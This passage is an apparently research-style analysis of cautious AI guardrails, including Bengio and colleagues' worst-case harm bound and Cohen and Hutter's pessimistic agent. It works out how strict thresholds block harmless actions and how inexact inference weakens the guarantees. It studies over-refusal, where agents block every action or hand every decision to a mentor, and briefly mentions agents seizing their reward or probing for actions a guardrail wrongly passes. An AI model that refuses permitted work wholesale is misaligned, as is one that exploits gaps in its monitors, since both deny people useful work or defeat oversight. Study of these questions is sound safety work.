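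Learning theorists call a problem of this kind "apple tasting", because a shopper finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyzes a learner that can choose which item to judge next but sees the right answer only when it accepts the item. Both bad apples eaten and good apples refused count as mistakes. When the true pattern is among those the learner considers, the number of mistakes can stay below a fixed limit or grow with the number of items, whether no faster than its logarithm, roughly as its square root, or in proportion to it.

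The growth rate depends on how much one taste reveals about the other apples. Mistakes grow with the square root of the number of apples when, for example, either every apple is bad or only one variety, which could be any of them, is good, so tasting a bad apple reveals little about the rest. If any combination of good and bad is possible, mistakes grow in proportion to the number of apples. The comparison with a guardrail is imperfect, because wasting a good apple and biting a bad one count equally here, while taking a bad action may be far worse than missing a good one.

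*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies the same difficulty in decisions about people. A bank, for instance, must make a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. The usual remedy is to accept some cases that look bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses a method that tastes apples that look bad with probability √((m+1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes so far and t is the number of apples tasted. After 3 mistakes and 400 apples, it would still taste one in ten apples that look bad. A strict guardrail forbids this kind of experiment, so the evidence must come from another source.

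Evidence about an action can come from other actions if the hypotheses connect them. In Bengio and colleagues' simulations, the agent chooses among ten options with overlapping features, so the result of one choice is evidence about the others. On the company's servers, harmless deletions of other folders count against the hypothesis that deleting old folders is dangerous, but not against the hypothesis that only this folder is dangerous.

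A prior that favors simple hypotheses partly solves this problem. A hypothesis that singles out one folder among 16,000 takes about 14 extra bits to specify. If each bit halves the prior weight, it starts at odds of about 1 in 16,000 against the simpler hypothesis. With α = 0.0001, those odds are too low for it to enter the plausible set. But the prior would exclude the hypothesis, and its warning, even if this folder really were the exception.

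Old records are another source, although they may describe only the safer cases. Administrators usually delete folders they have already checked, so a thousand harmless deletions in the logs may be weak evidence that deleting an unchecked folder is safe. Human staff can also carry out the action themselves, or supervise while the system does. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always tested their cars with a trained operator ready to take over, and could later work out what the car would have done alone.

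Simulation produces trials quickly and without real harm, which could greatly shorten testing when decisions are infrequent. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet their target, but one that receives a single input an hour needs about 32 years. They add that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, which removes much of the gain. Also, no number of simulated deletions will lower the odds of an alarmist hypothesis that predicts harm only from something the simulation omits, such as an old program that nobody documented.

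### Harm that nobody sees

Even a real trial provides little evidence if the harm might go unnoticed. Suppose someone would notice and record the harm only one time in ten. Under an alarmist hypothesis with harm probability p, the probability of recorded harm is then p/10, so ruling the hypothesis out takes ten times as many trials. At C = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that means 9,200 trials instead of 920. If nobody would ever record the harm, more trials do not change the odds.

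Delayed harm has the same effect until the delay is over. If nobody would miss the deleted records until an audit five years later, a thousand apparently harmless deletions last month are no evidence about that danger. The guardrail can use only deletions more than five years old as evidence, and by the time they are that old, the company may be using different software.

More trials also cannot settle a disagreement about what counts as harm. If only one of two hypotheses treats the loss of former employees' messages as harmful, somebody has to specify what the company means by harm.

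### When no action passes

Lowering C rules out actions one kind at a time, starting with those that have the least evidence behind them. Suppose the agent has records of 100,000 harmless file copies and 200 harmless database migrations, and α is 0.0001. It can migrate databases only if C is at least about 0.046, and copy files only if C is at least about 0.00009. At C = 0.01, it can still copy files but not migrate databases, even if both are perfectly safe. New kinds of work have the least evidence, so they are ruled out first, even though they may be why the company wanted the agent.

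By the same formula, if no action has more than n relevant harmless trials behind it, and each has an alarmist hypothesis that started with the same probability as the truth, every action is blocked once C is below ln(1/α)/n. For a million trials and α = 0.0001, this threshold is about 9 in a million. The earlier limit of one in a hundred million is roughly 900 times lower, so an agent with that record could do nothing.

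More evidence cannot prevent refusals if C is below the real risk of even the safest action. Every useful action on a server carries some chance of losing data, if only because a disk might fail at that moment. The company loses the work even though these refusals are not false blocks.

Treating some harms as infinitely bad leads to the same result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI, observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity in a risk assessment infinite. Any probability above zero would then be too high, so C would have to be 0. The paper points to the UK safety regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Unlike a guardrail with a single threshold, the nuclear limits described above include a range, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, where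 this principle applies. An operator in that range may continue to run the plant but must keep reducing the risk as far as is practicable.

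## How does the cost grow as more hypotheses are admitted?

A longer list of hypotheses makes the system less useful in two ways. Each hypothesis gets a smaller share of the prior, so the plausibility cut-off α has to fall, and the number of harmless trials each action needs rises modestly. More seriously, a long list is likely to contain alarmist hypotheses that match the truth on everything observed so far.

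### Sharing the prior among more hypotheses

Suppose a designer has no reason to favor any of N hypotheses and gives each a prior weight of 1/N. Bengio and colleagues do this in their simulations, where N is 1,024. The guarantee requires α to be below δ × P(i*), which in this case is δ/N. With N at 1,024 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005.

An action whose harm would be visible takes about ln(1/α)/C harmless trials to clear, which becomes ln(N/δ)/C. Because N is inside the logarithm, even enormous lists add little:

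| Hypotheses (N) | α must be below | Harmless trials at C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 990 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,700 |
| 1 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2,400 |
| 1 trillion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3,100 |

Making the list about a billion times longer roughly triples the number of trials. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 230 trials.

A long list of hypotheses makes the guardrail very strict at the start. With equal weights and no data, every hypothesis is in the plausible set, so any one of them can block an action. If each hypothesis independently had a 1 percent chance of wrongly implying that a given action is dangerous, the chance of a false block would be about 10 percent with 10 hypotheses, 63 percent with 100 and more than 99.99 percent with 1,024. A few thousand trials would correct this, but only if somebody can run them and the hypotheses predict different results.

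### A copy of the world with one trap in it

The twin hypothesis about the backup folder stayed on the list because it predicted harm only from an event that had never happened. Cohen and Hutter show that a rich enough list contains a similar hypothesis for every event simple enough to compute.

They prove this for their agent, which has a mentor and picks the plan with the best worst case across its most probable hypotheses. They call the agent β-pessimistic when these hypotheses have a combined posterior probability just over β. A plan's pessimistic value is its lowest expected future reward, between 0 and 1, under any of these hypotheses.

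In this design, 1−β has the same role as α. The set must include any hypothesis with a weight above 1−β, because the weights of all the others add up to less than β.

Cohen and Hutter write μ for the true hypothesis and w(μ) for its prior weight, P(i*). Let E be any event that depends on the history up to and including the agent's latest action, such as "the agent has wiped the customer database". The hypothesis μ_E is identical to μ until E first happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Let c_E be the ratio of their prior weights, w(μ_E)/w(μ). If each extra bit of description halves the prior weight and E takes 10 bits to describe, c_E is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

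### The Probably Respecting Precedent theorem

The theorem states that the agent will probably never be the first to cause E. If E ever happens, it will be because the mentor took the action that caused it. The probability that this fails is at most

(1−β) / (c_E × w(μ)).

Like the twin, μ_E matches the truth μ on everything the agent sees until E happens, so its weight stays at exactly c_E times that of μ. By Ville's inequality, the chance that misleading data ever cut the weight of μ to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.

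As long as the weight of μ_E is above 1−β, μ_E is in the set. Any plan that starts by causing E earns nothing under μ_E, so its pessimistic value is zero. The agent prefers any plan with a positive value, and the mentor decides if there is none. The agent can therefore cause E only if the weight of μ_E has fallen to 1−β or below. This requires the weight of μ to have fallen by a factor of c_E × w(μ)/(1−β), and the chance of that is at most the bound above.

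The denominator is the prior weight of μ_E, so 1−β has to be far smaller than that weight. Suppose w(μ) is 2⁻²⁰ and c_E is 2⁻¹⁰. Their product is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a failure rate of 1 percent requires 1−β to be near 10⁻¹¹, which makes the agent 99.999999999 percent pessimistic. A weight of 2⁻²⁰ assumes a very simple world, since 20 bits is less than three characters of text. If the true hypothesis took 1,000 bits to describe, 1−β would have to be about 10⁻³⁰⁶.

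Cohen and Hutter reply that w(μ) matters less than it appears to, because the mentor can first act alone for a long time, and the posterior at the end of that period can serve as the new prior. If this raised w(μ) to one half, 1−β could be about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the same event. The factor c_E would remain, because the mentor can change it only by causing E.

### Good firsts and bad ones

The proof does not assume that E is bad. This makes the theorem attractive for safety, because a designer can protect against a catastrophe without knowing how to define it. But the theorem applies equally to beneficial events that have never happened before, and Cohen and Hutter write that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty".

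Suppose a software vendor releases a patch for a security hole that attackers are already using. The agent that manages a company's servers has seen about 4,000 earlier patches installed without trouble, so it has ruled out the hypothesis that patches in general are disastrous, but not the hypothesis that this one is. Picking out one patch among about 4,000 takes 12 bits. If "installing a patch" takes another 10 bits, c_E is 2⁻²², and with w(μ) at one half, the copy has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. At 1−β = 10⁻¹¹, the copy is in the set by a wide margin, so the agent will not install the patch.

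At the looser setting of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the copy may drop out and the patch may go in. But for any catastrophe that takes 22 bits to describe, the theorem then bounds the probability of failure at about 41, which offers no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. The mechanism separates events by the length of their descriptions, which doesn't reliably track whether they are good or bad.

Long-term planning does not get around this. Cohen and Hutter's corollary "Change is useless" shows that, with the same high probability, a plan has no pessimistic value left once it causes E. This removes the agent's motive to seize control of its own reward, if nobody has done that before. It also removes the motive to build a better backup system, if the first use of that system counts as a simple enough event.

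Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem either, because leaving the hole open for one more day is also unprecedented. Suppose an agent has 1,024 possible actions and runs for a million steps. Specifying an event such as "taking action 57 at step 812,345" takes about 30 bits, 10 for the action and 20 for the step. At 1−β = 10⁻¹¹, with w(μ) at about one half, the set includes the copy for every event of up to 35 bits. Every action at every step would then have a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent would hand all million decisions to its mentor.

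In a forum post introducing his and Hutter's design, Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it is safe. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that any method that ignores what people value can both rule out all catastrophes and be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

The agent can still improve on its mentor by doing familiar things more often. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the agent learns to favor the one with the higher expected reward. They also argue informally that a 99 percent pessimistic agent should outperform people, because people often miss patterns that are 99 percent certain to be real. That is plausible, but the theorem required 99.999999999 percent in the example above, and far fewer patterns are that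 certain. Cohen guesses that good behavior would require much less pessimism in practice than the theorem does. If so, the agent might be useful, but its safety would depend on that guess and not on the proof.

The blocking should ease with experience, though perhaps very slowly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which studies agents that must stay close to an imitation of human behavior, notes that as training data grow, the events that remain unprecedented become more complex. For a fixed β, fewer of their copies would then stay in the set. The agent would be freer to try new things, and the theorem would protect against fewer of them.

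### When the copies are missing

The theorem requires that, for every hypothesis it contains, the hypothesis space also contains the copy of that hypothesis that turns disastrous when E happens. Cohen and Hutter meet this requirement by including every hypothesis that a computer can run within certain time and memory limits. If checking for E takes little enough computation, μ stays within those limits when the check is added, so μ_E is in the space. Protecting against delayed harm may require a larger space, because checking for the event "an action that will eventually cause E" may take far more computation than checking for E.

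A space without this property has neither the protection nor the blocking. Bengio and colleagues' simulation is close to such a case. Each hypothesis specifies which of ten features add to the reward, and harm occurs when the reward exceeds a limit. A hypothesis normally cannot make only one option dangerous, because the options share features. The exceptions are the roughly one in a hundred options that have a feature no other option shares. An error about that feature may go uncorrected until the agent tries the option.

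A designer could do something similar on the servers by considering only hypotheses under which all patches carry the same risk. With α = 0.00005, the 4,000 harmless installations would rule out any shared risk above about 0.0025. At C = 0.01, the guardrail would then allow the new patch immediately.

### What a narrow space leaves out

If this patch does wipe disks, however, the same guardrail will approve it. Proposition 4.5's guarantee does not apply because the true hypothesis was never on the list, and the system will report a risk of at most 0.0025 for an action that is certain to do harm.

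*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on Bengio and colleagues' paper, argues that this weakness is built into the approach. To confirm that the list of hypotheses contains the true one, someone would have to confirm that the system models the world well enough to predict harm, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the bound. The note adds that if the true hypothesis is missing, the guarantee fails outright rather than weakening gradually.

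That last point is a little too strong for prediction. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior can still settle on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth. This doesn't help much with harm, because the hypothesis that all patches carry the same risk may predict thousands of installations almost perfectly and still be wrong about the one that matters. The note's main argument therefore stands, and it gives designers a reason to use wider hypothesis spaces, which contain the alarmist copies.

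### Can a better prior escape the dilemma?

If the prior admits every hypothesis but gives simpler ones more weight, the complexity of the true hypothesis matters more than the number of hypotheses. If the true hypothesis takes K bits to describe, the cut-off α must be below δ × 2⁻ᴷ to keep it in the plausible set at the start, when its weight is tiny. That cut-off is much too low later on. Once the true hypothesis has gained most of the weight, a copy of it that takes b extra bits has a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵇ, so the copy stays in the set unless b is more than about K + log₂(1/δ). With δ = 0.05, this covers every event of up to about 24 bits when K = 20, and up to about 1,004 bits when K = 1,000.

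There is also no neutral way to measure simplicity. The length of a description depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of language can determine how an agent behaves. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that averages over all computable environments and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Their "dogmatic prior" gives extra weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some arbitrary policy and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a small reward, ε, from doing so. The weight on the punishing environment never changes, because an agent that conforms never tests it.

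The worst-case rule is also much more sensitive to this kind of threat than AIXI is. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the punishing environment has a posterior weight of 1/(1+ε), which is 99 percent when ε is 0.01. A pessimistic agent at 1−β = 10⁻¹¹ would obey the same threat at a weight of one in ten billion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can alleviate AIXI's problem, for instance by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, but a guardrail exists partly to prevent such experiments.

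An informative prior could instead give less weight to specific alarmist copies. The company might know that this vendor tests its patches thoroughly and make the copy for the new patch a thousand times less likely. The patch would then be more likely to be allowed, but the bound on the failure probability for that event would also be multiplied by a thousand, from 1 percent to a meaningless 1,000 percent. This is sensible if the company is right about the vendor, but the protection then depends on knowing which firsts are dangerous, and Cohen and Hutter hoped to avoid needing that knowledge.

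### Can structure connect new cases to old ones?

Structural assumptions are more promising, because they let evidence about familiar cases count towards new ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that such assumptions are needed and what they can achieve. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. They first prove that if the mentor's policy could be anything, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

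The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the right action in one section is unrelated to the right action in any other. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of harm, but over many wrong guesses harm becomes nearly certain.

Two assumptions remove the problem. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a class that is simple enough to learn when catastrophes are not possible. Second, an action that the mentor would take in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one, and the distance between the two situations must limit the difference in risk. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. As the number of steps grows, both its added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks for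 help approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same approach to environments that actions can change permanently.

The second assumption excludes the alarmist copies because it implies that a patch closely resembling 4,000 safe ones cannot be disastrous. If the assumption is false, the guarantee fails, as it does when a list of hypotheses omits the true one. Learning can also be slow. When n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that allows questions on 10 percent of a million steps when n is 1, and on 72 percent when n is 10.

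*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) analyzes a method for learning from a fixed dataset. The method chooses the policy with the best worst case among models consistent with the data. If the true model is in the class of models considered, the method can match any policy that the data cover, meaning that the data include the situations and actions the policy would lead to. A larger class requires more data, much as dilution does. But if a policy depends on an action that is missing from the data source, more data from that source won't bring the policy within the guarantee.

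Uehara and Sun show that when a system divides into separate factors, the data need to cover only each factor, not every combination. Suppose the records include patches on every type of hardware and every version of the operating system, but not on one particular pairing of the two. If a patch's effect on each part does not depend on the other, the agent can treat that pairing as covered. It could not do so if the type of hardware were missing from the records, or if the pairing itself caused a fault.

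A designer who is unsure of the structure might put 99.9 percent of the prior on a structured space and spread the rest over a wide one. This makes the averaging rule nearly as permissive as it would be with the structured space alone, because the alarmist copies share at most a thousandth of the prior. It does not make the worst-case rule similarly permissive. To keep the guarantee if the truth is in the wide space, α has to be a thousand times smaller than that space alone would require. The weights of the alarmist copies shrink by the same factor, so the same copies stay in the plausible set and block the same actions.

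## How much extra caution does inexact inference require?

The calculations so far assume that the system knows the exact posterior weights and the exact harm probability under each hypothesis. A real system only approximates them, so it needs a safety margin to keep its guarantee. The size of the margin depends on whether the designer can bound the error in each harm estimate, the error in each posterior weight, or only the distance between the computed posterior as a whole and the exact one.

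### Errors in the harm estimates

Suppose each estimate of harm probability may be too high or too low by up to ε. To ensure that every action it allows has a true harm probability of at most C, the guardrail must reject any action whose estimate exceeds C − ε. An action with a true risk of p may get an estimate as high as p + ε, so it is sure to pass only if p is at most C − 2ε. Even a harmless action is sure to pass only if ε is at most C/2.

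Deleting the obsolete backup folder carries a true risk of 0.001. With a risk threshold of C = 0.01, the deletion is sure to pass if the estimation error ε is at most 0.0045. With C = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the guardrail would only allow actions with an estimated risk of −0.009 or less. It would therefore block every action, because a probability can't be negative.

Smaller limits require more accurate estimates. The earlier limit of one in a hundred million per action would require estimates accurate to within five in a billion.

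Errors that shrink with the risk reduce usefulness less than absolute errors do. If every estimate is within a factor of ten of the true risk, the guardrail can require an estimate of at most C/10 and still allow every action with a true risk below C/100. At C = 0.001, that includes every action with a risk below one in 100,000. Total refusal therefore results from absolute errors, where an estimate may be off by 0.01 even if the true risk is zero.

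The averaging rule and the worst-case rule need the same margin here, because changing every harm probability by at most ε changes both the average and the maximum by at most ε.

### Errors in the posterior weights

Now suppose the harm estimates are exact, but each computed weight may be too high or too low by a factor of up to e^η. For simplicity, let the plausible set contain every hypothesis with a weight of at least α. A hypothesis whose true weight is α may have a computed weight of only α × e^(−η), so the cut-off on computed weights has to fall to that level to include it. Because computed weights may also be too high, the lowered cut-off can admit hypotheses with true weights as low as α × e^(−2η).

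With η = 3, e^η is about 20 and e^(2η) is about 400. A designer who wants α to be 0.01 has to set the cut-off at 0.0005, which may admit hypotheses with true weights of only 0.000025. Without the correction, the only-copy hypothesis, with a true weight of 0.02, could get a computed weight of 0.001 and fall below the cut-off of 0.01. The guardrail would then permit the deletion.

The lower cut-off has little effect when harmless trials can rule out the alarmist hypotheses. It adds up to 2η/C trials, which at C = 0.01 and α = 0.0001 raises the number from 920 to about 1,520. The effect is greater for copies of the true hypothesis that predict disaster from one unprecedented event, because no trials count against them. A factor of 400 in weight corresponds to almost nine bits of description. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so the set may include copies for about 400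 times as many events.

An η of 3 may also be optimistic. A posterior weight depends on the product of the probabilities of the observations, so small errors accumulate. If the log probability of each observation is off by 0.001 in the same direction, η reaches 10 after 10,000 observations, and the set could admit hypotheses with posterior weights almost 500 million times smaller than intended. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would mostly cancel, and η would be around 0.1.

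The averaging rule is no safer against this kind of error. With η = 3, a hypothesis with a computed weight of 0.02 may have a true weight of 0.4. If the only-copy hypothesis has that true weight, the average harm probability is at least 0.12, so a designer who wanted to be certain would have to block the deletion under either rule.

### A bound on the overall error

Theoretical results often bound the total variation distance rather than either of these errors directly. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If the computed posterior is within ε of the exact one by this measure, the average harm probability is off by at most ε, because every harm probability lies between 0 and 1. The averaging rule can then use C − ε as its threshold.

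The worst-case rule has no such protection, because an error of ε can eliminate any hypothesis with a weight of ε or less by moving its weight to another. In the folder example, an error of 0.02 could change the weights from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.92, 0.08 and 0. The average harm probability would fall from 0.0075 to about 0.0016, a change well within the bound. But the highest harm probability in the plausible set would fall from 0.30 to 0.008, and the worst-case rule would permit a deletion that it should have blocked.

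If a hypothesis has a computed weight of zero, lowering the cut-off can't restore it unless the cut-off falls to zero, which admits every hypothesis on the list. The guarantee holds only if the inference error ε is smaller than δ × P(i*), the lowest weight the guarantee allows for the true hypothesis. With N equally weighted hypotheses and a failure probability δ of 0.05, that limit is 0.05/N, whereas the averaging rule at C = 0.01 tolerates an error of 0.005 however long the list is.

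Sampling can also miss hypotheses with low weight. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) studies methods that generate several responses from a language model and select one. It proves that if a response has probability q each time, a method that selects from M independent responses returns it with probability at most 1 − (1 − q)^M, even if the method always identifies the best response, because it can't select one that the model never generated. Likewise, it takes about 3/w draws from the exact posterior to have a 95 percent chance of drawing a hypothesis with weight w.

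| Equally weighted hypotheses | Lowest weight to allow for (δ = 0.05) | Draws to find a hypothesis of that weight | Draws to estimate the average harm to within 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 61,000 | 74,000 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 60 million | 74,000 |
| 1 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 60 billion | 74,000 |

The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, also at 95 percent confidence.

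A program can search for hypotheses instead of drawing them at random. In their paper on the worst-case rule, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to find hypotheses that are both plausible and alarming. But a search that finds none does not prove that none exist, and they write that approximating the plausible set is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone.

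The worst-case rule is more fragile under inexact inference than the averaging rule. Its advantage is that it accounts for a true hypothesis even when that hypothesis has little weight, but these are the hypotheses an approximation is most likely to miss. Missing one makes the guardrail less cautious, and this can't be detected from its output. The risk ends once the true hypothesis has most of the weight, because a small error can no longer remove it.

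### Can anyone certify the error?

All these margins require a known limit on the error, and the common methods of approximating a posterior rarely come with one.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, but the optimizer that searches for that member may settle on a poor one. *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression* (2026) gives error bounds that depend on how close the optimizer gets to the best possible fit, but notes that neither local convergence nor a finite number of validation checks can certify these bounds.

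Markov chain Monte Carlo moves between hypotheses so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its weight. Researchers usually run several chains and stop when a few diagnostics look good. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) gives an example in which this stopping rule fails badly. The target has two well-separated clusters of equal probability, and four chains start in the same cluster. After 20,000 steps each, none has reached the other cluster, so the total variation error is about 0.5. Yet in 30 repetitions, a standard statistic that compares variation between chains with variation within them never rose above 1.0023, which is below a common limit of 1.01.

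Matsui Smola proves that no finite set of such diagnostics can certify convergence, even if each one is measured exactly. Running more chains does not solve the problem, because chains can agree and still share the same error. A bound is possible if the designer assumes a limit on how much of the error the diagnostics miss, but that assumption needs to be justified.

Neural amortized inference trains a network on simulated cases so that it can produce a posterior for a new case almost immediately. Bengio and colleagues think it could plausibly make their guardrail fast enough. The automatic diagnostics in *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a software library for this method, summarize results over many datasets, so they can look good even when the network is badly wrong about the case at hand. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) finds that even many simulations do not guarantee a conservative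 posterior.

Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, derive an error bound for a sampler that alternates between a neural network's draws and conventional updates. If the sampler starts from the exact posterior, its total variation error after t rounds is at most √(tD/2), where D measures the network's error averaged over the exact posterior. With D = 0.0001, the bound is 0.07 after 100 rounds, but after 20,000 it reaches 1, the largest possible error, and is useless. The sampler's actual long-run error can also be close to 1 in some problems, however small D is. This happens when the network is accurate across almost all of the posterior but wrong in a rare region that the sampler is slow to leave.

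Certified error bounds exist for narrower problems. *Data-informed posterior approximation for Bayesian linear inverse problems* (2026) provides bounds that a program can update as it runs with negligible extra computation. *Error bounds for approximate posteriors from likelihood-informed reduced-order models* (2026) bounds the errors in the posterior's mean and covariance when a faster model replaces a slower one. *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (2025) gives tight upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of variational inference for two families of models. For approximate learning from a stream of data, *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) derives bounds that guarantee stability but are "generally not computable in practice."

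Certificates also tend to weaken as problems grow. *Self-Certifying Transport MCMC via Dual Spectral-Gap Certificates* (Hu, 2026) develops two certificates for samplers that use a neural network to propose each move. The first certifies how fast the sampler converges across nearly the whole range of its proposals. It works with two or five unknown quantities, weakens from about six, and is effectively useless by 20. The second still works with 20 because it leaves out the small share of proposals for which the network's fit is most extreme.

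Leaving these out might be acceptable for an averaging rule if they also have little weight under the exact posterior, which Hu estimates but does not prove. Omitting them is more serious for the worst-case rule, because a true hypothesis with little weight could be among those left out.

### Does this mean refusing everything?

These results support a strong argument that caution destroys usefulness. A guarantee needs a margin at least as large as the real error. Nobody can certify the error of inference over the huge range of hypotheses that a capable AI system would need, so the only margin certain to be large enough is 1, which rules out every action. Any smaller margin is a guess, and the guarantee holds only if that guess is at least as large as the real error.

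The argument is right about what anyone can prove at present, but it treats uncertified errors as large, and measured errors can be small. Stevenson and colleagues tested their sampler on a model of mathematics scores for 256,416 students in 54 countries, with 21,757 unknown quantities. They chose a model for which a conventional sampler could serve as a reference, and trained a classifier to tell the two samplers' results apart. The classifier was right 50.8 percent of the time when given only the quantities shared by all countries, barely better than guessing, and 76.4 percent of the time when given all the quantities.

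An accuracy of 76.4 percent in telling the two samplers' outputs apart implies a total variation distance of at least 0.53. A guardrail that used this distance as its margin would block every action, even though the samplers agreed closely about most individual quantities. A guardrail needs an accurate harm probability only for the proposed action, which may depend on just a few quantities that the system estimates well. The designer would have to check this for the harm in question, but an open-ended model of the world has no reference sampler to check against.

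Very small errors are sometimes practical to achieve, too. Kurennoy and colleagues analyze a sampler that generates candidates from an approximate distribution and accepts or rejects each one. If no outcome is more than K times as probable under the exact distribution as under the approximate one, the total variation error after M candidates is at most (1 − 1/K)^M. With K = 1,000, about 9,900 candidates reduce this bound to 0.00005, roughly the error level required under the worst-case rule for 1,024 hypotheses.

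But the designer has to know K beforehand, because Kurennoy and colleagues show that no statistic computed from the candidates alone can guarantee that the remaining error is small. In one of their examples, the number of candidates needed also grows exponentially with the length of the response. Hypotheses detailed enough to describe a company's servers might cause the same problem. For a list as short as 1,024, a program can calculate every weight and needs almost no margin. The argument for total refusal therefore applies mainly to the large, open-ended hypothesis spaces that a general-purpose system would use.

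A designer who cannot rule out a large inference error can accept a weaker guarantee instead of refusing everything. If the chance that the error exceeds the margin is 5 percent, and δ is also 5 percent, the bound still holds with a probability of at least 90 percent. The estimated chance of exceeding the margin is a judgment based on tests and may be wrong, so designers can add other precautions, such as falling back on a safe policy when separate inference runs disagree, or consulting a set of alternative posteriors.

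### LawZero's margins

Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero take this conditional approach in Claim 4.18 of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They assume that the predictor's answer is very probably within some margin of the exact posterior probability. If the answer is inside an interval and more than that margin from either end, the exact probability is very probably inside the interval too. This is possible only if the interval is wider than twice the margin. For the interval from 0 to C, the margin must be less than C/2, which is the earlier condition on the error.

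The claim is correct, but it only explains how to use an error bound that is already known. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the error becomes small on almost all the queries the deployed system receives. From this they prove that unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries. Those queries might not stay rare if an agent learned to look for actions that the guardrail wrongly treats as safe. Bengio and colleagues list this danger among the open problems in their earlier work on the worst-case rule.

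More computing power reduces the error, though perhaps slowly. The predictor can improve an answer by averaging over sampled explanations, and the random error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Reducing this error from 0.01 to 0.0005, as C = 0.001 requires, would take 400 times as many samples. Extra samples would not correct any bias in the network that evaluates them.

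The guardrail withholds an answer when the predicted log odds of harm rise by a set amount. Bengio and colleagues say the designer should set this trigger conservatively to allow for estimation error, and that the system should abstain when its uncertainty is large, but they give no formula for either. The trigger also depends on ratios, whereas the accuracy assumption limits absolute differences. An absolute error of 0.001 could therefore hide an elevenfold rise in risk, from 0.0001 to 0.0011. Their analysis cuts off extremely low probabilities before calculating log odds, which limits the problem but also hides any change below the cut-off.

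Bengio and colleagues' main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss before training begins. The second is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. They argue that the fraction is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users through 100 crucial replies to each. If 1 percent of predictors would underestimate the harm of any given reply, and these errors were independent, only a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors. They call the figure illustrative and acknowledge that neither number in the bound can be computed directly in practice.

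This argument does not cover the company's servers, where a single underestimate could be enough to lose the records. Bengio and colleagues leave harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes outside the paper's scope, along with corrections for finite data and computing power. These corrections would determine how large the margin has to be, and so how many harmless actions the guardrail would block.

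Their averaging rule makes the problem easier, because an average can be accurate even if the approximation drops some low-weight hypotheses. For future work, they suggest estimating the predictor's error explicitly, so that the guardrail could widen its margin only where the predictor is unreliable. The estimator would also make errors, and it would have to be most accurate on the rare queries where the predictor is most overconfident.

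## How often have cautious rules blocked harmless actions in tests?

Bengio and colleagues tested the worst-case rule in a simulation with only 1,024 hypotheses, few enough for exact inference. Even so, the rule rejected almost every action at its most cautious settings. Other kinds of caution have reduced usefulness less in tests. One recent set of guardrails for AI agents caused no measurable loss of usefulness, but they work very differently from the worst-case rule.

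### The exploding bandit

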